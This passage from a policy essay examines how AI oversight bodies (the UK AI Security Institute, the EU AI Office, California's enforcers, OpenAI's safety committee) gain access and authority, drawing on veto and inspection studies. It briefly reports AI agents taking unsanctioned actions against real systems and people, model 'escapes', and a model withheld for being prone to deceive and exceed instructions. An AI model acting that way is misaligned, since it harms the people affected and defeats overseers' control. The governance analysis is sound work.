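In these jurisdictions, 48 per cent of the 144 bodies with some role in governing AI have some enforcement power, but most of those are ministries and regulators that existed long before they took on AI. Only four of the 31 bodies created specifically for AI have such powers: the AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates and a Kenyan office that so far exists only in a bill. The people who understand the models therefore usually work in different institutions from the people who can impose a penalty.

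The institutes would have little law to enforce anyway. The survey found 136 provisions on evaluating AI, six of them in binding law. Only two of those six, in the EU and Korea, require the company that built a model to evaluate it.

These counts measure formal authority, and Schwab and colleagues warn that real authority can differ. A Japanese expert told them that companies in Japan take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the Emirates, a bank could lose its licence if it ignores the central bank's guidance on AI. Both examples depend on an existing relationship in which the government can hurt the company later, so a foreign AI developer that needs no licence has less to fear.

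Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-known test of whether a body can influence AI companies without the power to compel them. The government set it up in 2023 with £100 million of initial funding. It tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, but it has no statutory mandate and can test only the models that companies choose to submit. Its work can still be valuable. In July 2026 it disclosed 19 events, across ten rounds of testing, in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real systems or people. The disclosure helped outsiders see that OpenAI's escapes were part of a wider problem.

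### Do institutes get better access without powers?

Supporters of this arrangement argue that companies show the institute more because it cannot punish them. A developer might let a friendly scientist test an unreleased model but would refer a regulator to its lawyers. There is some support for this in aviation, where NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots since 1976, largely because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the FAA, the regulator that can suspend their licences. An institute without powers can also start work quickly, while a regulator may wait years for legislation.

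In the aviation example, NASA can be lenient because the FAA inspects and grounds aircraft. Britain's institute has no equivalent partner for frontier models, which complicates the comparison.

Medicine is a better counterexample. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the accountability of the US Food and Drug Administration's system for AI medical devices as "strong". The agency had authorised more than 1,250 such devices by early 2025, and it can order recalls or withdraw its approval. Companies give it their evidence because they cannot sell the device otherwise. Most of these devices do one narrow task, which makes them much easier to assess than a frontier model. Still, the system shows that an agency can have both detailed access and the power to refuse approval.

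Voluntary access is also least reliable when testing matters most, because a developer that suspects a serious problem has a strong reason to delay the test. The institute may also soften its reports to get invited back, and METR faces the same pressure.

A government could keep much of the developers' candour by separating testing from enforcement. The law would require developers to submit their most capable models, so access would no longer be voluntary. The institute would report problems to the developer in confidence and give it, say, 30 days to fix them. It would refer the case to a regulator only if the developer refused or the danger was immediate, and the regulator could then stop the release. Developers would be more guarded than they are with an institute that cannot refer cases, but the institute would also see models they would have preferred to withhold.

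### Capacity and politics at the EU and California

The EU AI Office has the powers that the other institutes lack, so its capacity matters more. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff. Not all of them examine frontier models, because the office also promotes AI research and the use of AI in European industry. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, one of its five units dealt with AI safety and another with regulation and compliance.

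Critics could say that the office has the same conflict of duties as MMS. Carrigan's research suggests checking whether the promotional work changes enforcement decisions before reorganising the office. A more urgent question is how many of its staff can run a difficult evaluation or tell when a developer's results are implausible. The office has to compete with AI companies for these specialists while paying public salaries.

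As a department of the Commission, the AI Office also answers to the commissioners, who weigh an AI case against trade, defence and relations with the United States. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. If the expected cases against OpenAI and Anthropic stall, the cause may be political decisions made above the AI Office's staff.

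California's two main enforcers have different problems. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, mostly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. It needs people who can read a report about a deceptive model and recognise what is missing. The attorney general's office has thousands of employees, but they handle legal work for the whole state. Its suit against OpenAI shows it is willing to act, but it will need enough technical staff to argue with OpenAI's experts for years, possibly while investigating other developers. Legislators could fund a permanent technical team so that new cases don't pull specialists off earlier ones.

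An attorney general is also an elected politician. That gives Rob Bonta independence from the governor and a reason to take on an unpopular company, but a successor may have different priorities. A private right to sue, which SB 53 lacks for its safety rules, would offer some protection against that.

### AI companies' influence on policy

For the 2024 study *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande asked 17 experts about capture in American AI policy. The experts mostly feared corrosive capture, which leads to weak rules or none. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues politicians discussed, 13 mentioned lobbying and similar advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The study shows what informed people believed in the early years of the debate, but it can't show that the companies' efforts changed a particular policy.

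Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. This is evidence that the industry had access to senators, but they may have invited companies for their expertise, and a witness list doesn't show whose advice they took. The late amendments that narrowed SB 53 come closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test, because companies had lobbied against a stronger earlier text that can be compared with the final one.

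There are good reasons to expect more regulatory capture in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely when an industry changes quickly, its companies know much more than their regulators, and resources are concentrated in a few companies, and AI meets all three conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a central regulator would also face pressure from outside the AI industry, because lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could all want it to protect them from competition by AI. A regulator whose job is limited to catastrophic risks would give those groups less to lobby for.

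### The contest over state AI laws

An industry can also deal with a determined enforcer by having a higher authority remove the enforcer's powers. As an example of how corrosive capture might work, Carpenter and Moss describe how federal banking agencies removed state powers in the 1990s and early 2000s by ruling that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks and federal savings institutions.

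In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban that July. Supporters failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 was still in force when the state sued OpenAI in November 2026.

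The industry is divided over regulation and has spent heavily on political groups. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a group that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million and favours a single national framework. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger safeguards.

Wanting a federal law is not evidence of capture. Fifty different sets of rules could burden small developers without making anyone safer, and state steamboat laws failed partly because boats crossed state lines. It is easy to show that companies have lobbied for an override. Carpenter and Moss's test also requires showing that the override would move policy away from the public interest, which is harder and depends on what replaces the state laws. A ten-year ban on state laws, with no federal safety rules, would have removed duties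 without replacing them. A federal law with stronger duties and a capable enforcer could be an improvement even if every AI company supported it.

Carpenter and Moss also think deregulation by elected legislators is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters can punish legislators. This makes an open vote in Congress easier to defend than an agency ruling or a clause hidden in a defence bill.

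If a federal law overrode state AI laws immediately, California's attorney general could lose the power to enforce SB 53 years before a federal agency had hired any evaluators. Congress could prevent this gap by keeping each state law in force until the federal agency had issued its own rules on the same subject and had the staff to enforce them.

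## Tell a power that deters from one that does nothing

An oversight power may go unused because it works. If a company expects its safety committee to block a dangerous release, it may fix the model or drop the plan before the committee meets, so the committee never has to object. This is called anticipatory compliance. It is a serious objection to judging overseers by their visible record, because someone who counts fines and blocked releases could mistake an effective overseer for a weak one.

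But defenders of a useless committee can make the same argument. To tell the two apart, an outsider has to look at what the company did, not at how busy the overseer was.

### How an unused veto changes a bill

The US president's veto is a well-studied example. Presidents vetoed only about 2 per cent of the bills Congress passed between 1945 and 1992, according to the political scientist Charles Cameron in *The Presidential Veto*. The rate was as high as 20 per cent for very important bills when the president's party did not control all of Congress.

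Cameron explains that a veto normally requires disagreement and some uncertainty. If Congress knows exactly what the president will accept, it can write a bill he is barely willing to sign. Vetoes happen mostly when Congress misjudges him, so the number of vetoes is a poor guide to the strength of the power. Presidents have had the same constitutional veto power since 1950, but they have vetoed an average of about 3.5 public bills per two-year Congress under unified government and just over 12 under divided government.

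*Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric* (Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann, 2000) examines a sample of 443 bills, 106 of which a president had threatened to veto. Congress made some concessions on 63 of the threatened bills, gave the president everything he asked for on 10, and conceded nothing on 33. The true share with concessions was probably higher than the sample's 69 per cent, because the sample over-represents vetoed bills by design, and every threatened bill that a president signed contained a concession. The study also leaves out bills that Congress abandoned after a threat.

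Presidents vetoed all 33 bills on which Congress conceded nothing. But they signed 27 others that met only some of their objections, so a veto threat was often a bargaining position.

Nobody can measure the veto's total effect because, as Cameron points out, every president has had veto power. But bills did move towards the president's position after he threatened to veto them.

An overseer that has never recorded an objection may be deterring the company, but the company may have wanted the same thing as the overseer, or may have known that the overseer would never object. Deterrence becomes a less likely explanation as more decisions pass without an objection, because the company would have to predict the overseer correctly every time. Congress and the president negotiate constantly, yet under divided government they fail to agree on as many as a fifth of the most important bills.

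### When twice as many inspections achieved little

Counting what an overseer does can also make it look stronger than it is. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in Gujarat that doubled the state regulator's rate of inspection at randomly chosen plants. Compliance rose only slightly.

The experiment covered 960 highly polluting plants, according to J-PAL's project summary, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The researchers put 481 of them in the treatment group. Each plant in that group was due at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter, which averages about three a year. The regulator could not choose which of these plants received the extra visits.

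The experiment increased enforcement activity but did not significantly reduce average pollution. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) report that treated plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking the rules. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, those emitting at least five times the legal limit, or to impose costly penalties.

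Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting. The extra inspections were assigned at random, so most went to plants the regulator had little reason to penalise. When the regulator could choose which plants to inspect, it used what it knew about each one. The researchers estimate that it would inspect half the plants less than once a year, while it might inspect the plants it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year.

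Suppose that 5 in 100 plants pollute badly enough for the regulator to shut them down. A hundred random visits would find about five such plants. If inspectors used past readings and complaints to pick plants with a one-in-four chance of being that dirty, they would find about five in 20 visits.

In the researchers' model, inspections that the regulator assigned at its discretion reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure is less certain than the experimental results because it depends on the model's assumptions. It also only partly supports discretion, because Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Discretion can also let inspectors favour their friends.

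### Two studies of workplace safety

Random inspections did much better in California. Between 1996 and 2006, the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine told Congress about a study he conducted with Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, which compared 409 of the selected firms with 409 similar firms in the same industries and regions.

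The inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries, and their injury claims cost 26 per cent less. The improvement lasted at least five years, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. The figures come from workers' compensation claims rather than the firms' own logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make injuries appear to rise.

Levine compared the study to a clinical trial, but the US Department of Labor's review of it, also titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rated its evidence as moderate. The researchers did not know the full list of firms Cal/OSHA had drawn from, so they had to assemble the comparison group themselves.

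Cal/OSHA could have inspected the comparison firms too. The 9.4 per cent therefore measures only the additional effect of an actual inspection, beyond the effect of the threat of one. Levine notes that the method cannot measure how the threat affects other workplaces. If the threat alone had made every firm comply, the study would have found that inspections had no effect.

Johnson (2020) later studied that kind of wider effect in *Regulation by Shaming*. In 2009 the federal safety agency, OSHA, began issuing press releases about companies that broke safety rules. The policy required one whenever a fine reached $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming*. A company fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. Johnson used this cutoff to estimate how publicity affected other workplaces.

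Other workplaces broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries after a press release. Violations at other companies within about three miles fell by 73 per cent, according to an American Economic Association summary. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. His evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers.

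OSHA still needed its inspectors, because it had to find a violation and impose a large fine before it had anything to publicize.

### Why the results differ

The three studies measured different outcomes, so their percentages are not directly comparable. They also tested different interventions. In Gujarat, the treatment doubled a plant's chance of an inspection but barely changed its chance of a costly penalty, which is the p in the deterrence formula pF > G.

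Employers in California also had more to gain from complying than a polluting factory does. Levine estimates that one random inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 in injury costs over five years. When a factory cleans up its waste, the owner pays and the neighbours get most of the benefit. So some Californian firms may have acted on what an inspector told them even if they didn't fear a fine.

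OSHA's press releases had the largest reach because they told many employers at once that a violation could cost them their reputation.

### Four questions for an outsider

Together with the veto research, these studies suggest four questions to ask about any oversight power.

1. **Did plans change after the power was announced?** The best evidence is a dated plan from before the announcement and a different one from afterwards, like a bill that Congress rewrote after a veto threat. Something else may have caused the change, though. A company that expects to bargain may also pad its first plan with things it is happy to give up.

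2. **Has the overseen ever borne a cost it would have avoided?** A delayed product or a lost sale counts. A citation with no penalty attached, like many of those in Gujarat, is much weaker evidence.

3. **Did behaviour change at a threshold?** If a duty begins at a certain level of risk, companies should act differently just above it and just below it. A difference shows that they care about the threshold, but they may be evading it, as Gujarat's auditors did.

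4. **What happened the first time the overseen refused?** An overseer who carries out a threat makes the next one more believable. One who backs down teaches everyone that refusing is safe. If nobody has ever refused, this question has no answer yet.

Costs and refusals deserve the most weight because they are hard to fake. A company can easily publish a more cautious plan, but it will rarely give up a profitable release just to make its overseer look strong.

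### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release, but there is no public record of it doing so. Its chair, Zico Kolter, said that OpenAI's agreements with state officials largely confirmed powers the committee already had (Fortune, 2025). The committee dates from 2024, so a search for plans that OpenAI changed should start in that year.

OpenAI changed its release plans at least three times in 2026, starting with the limited preview of GPT-5.6 that the government requested in June. In August, OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

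On 28 September, OpenAI held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due out in October. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, it was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions.

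Neither account mentions the committee, and Jackson describes the decision as "seemingly unilateral" on OpenAI's part.

| Question | OpenAI's public record |
|---|---|
| Did plans change? | Yes, but about two years after the committee began, and the government had asked for one of the changes |
| Did OpenAI bear a cost? | Yes. It withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic |
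| Did behaviour change at a threshold? | Unclear. OpenAI slowed Astra over its hacking ability in August, then released GPT-6 Astra in September despite rating it Critical for cybersecurity |
| What happened after a refusal? | No known case of OpenAI refusing a request from the committee |

OpenAI evidently does hold models back sometimes, at a real disadvantage to itself. The committee may have demanded the September delay, or staff may have recommended it because they expected the committee to object. But OpenAI might equally have delayed without a committee, since it was under heavy pressure after the Hugging Face intrusion and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

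The committee's silence is weak evidence against it, and a short calculation shows why. Let t be the chance that an effective committee would leave a public trace on any one release, such as a reported objection. A powerless committee would leave none. After n releases without a trace, someone who began with even odds should put the probability that the committee is effective at

(1 − t)ⁿ / (1 + (1 − t)ⁿ)

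With ten releases, the answer is about 3 per cent if t is 30 per cent, and about 37 per cent if t is 5 per cent. Confidential proceedings keep t low, which protects weak committees from suspicion and prevents effective ones from earning credit.

Four kinds of document would largely settle the question for GPT-6.1 Astra:

- **Release plans**, starting with the one in force before the committee saw any safety results.
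- **The committee's minutes and requests, with dates.** If executives had already decided to hold the model before the committee discussed it, the committee did not order the delay.
- **The internal recommendation to delay.** A note from safety staff that the committee would reject the model would be anticipatory compliance in writing.
- **Records of any disagreement**, including whether OpenAI followed the committee's view.

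Counting the committee's objections would not be enough, because the committee could raise the count by asking for trivial changes. Gujarat's regulator similarly issued more citations without imposing more costly penalties.

Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, made a similar request in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He welcomed the delay but said outsiders need a way to determine how such decisions are made. An outside evaluator could read the documents and publish a short finding without revealing anything sensitive about the model. For future releases, OpenAI could give the evaluator its release plan when training ends, before the committee's review, so the evaluator could compare the plan with what the company did. The comparison would miss any concession OpenAI made during training but catch many later ones.

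### Why failures dominate the evidence

Much of the detailed evidence about oversight comes from cases where it failed, because official inquiries follow disasters. Investigators wrote hundreds of pages about the Deepwater Horizon explosion, but governments don't appoint commissions to explain why other rigs didn't explode.

Investigating only failures can make an ordinary weakness look like the cause of a disaster. Suppose that 80 of 100 regulators are short of staff and that 10 per cent of regulators fail, whatever their staffing. Inquiries into the ten failures would find a staff shortage in eight, even though well-staffed regulators failed just as often. An inquiry can still trace how a particular failure happened, such as which test a crew misread, but it cannot show how often the same weakness did no harm.

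Reforms that follow a disaster are also likely to look more effective than they are. Levine notes that injury rates usually fall soon after a sharp rise, so an inspector who arrives after a serious accident may get credit for an improvement that would have happened anyway.

Voluntary schemes have the opposite problem, because they attract companies that already perform well. Companies in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs report injury rates far below their industry's average, but Levine points out that they needed a below-average rate to join. Likewise, an AI developer that invites evaluators in may already have been more careful than its competitors.

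Researchers can avoid both biases by choosing cases before they know the outcomes. An evaluator with access to several developers could pick a few model releases at random each year and reconstruct how the company decided on each one, including the releases where nothing went wrong.
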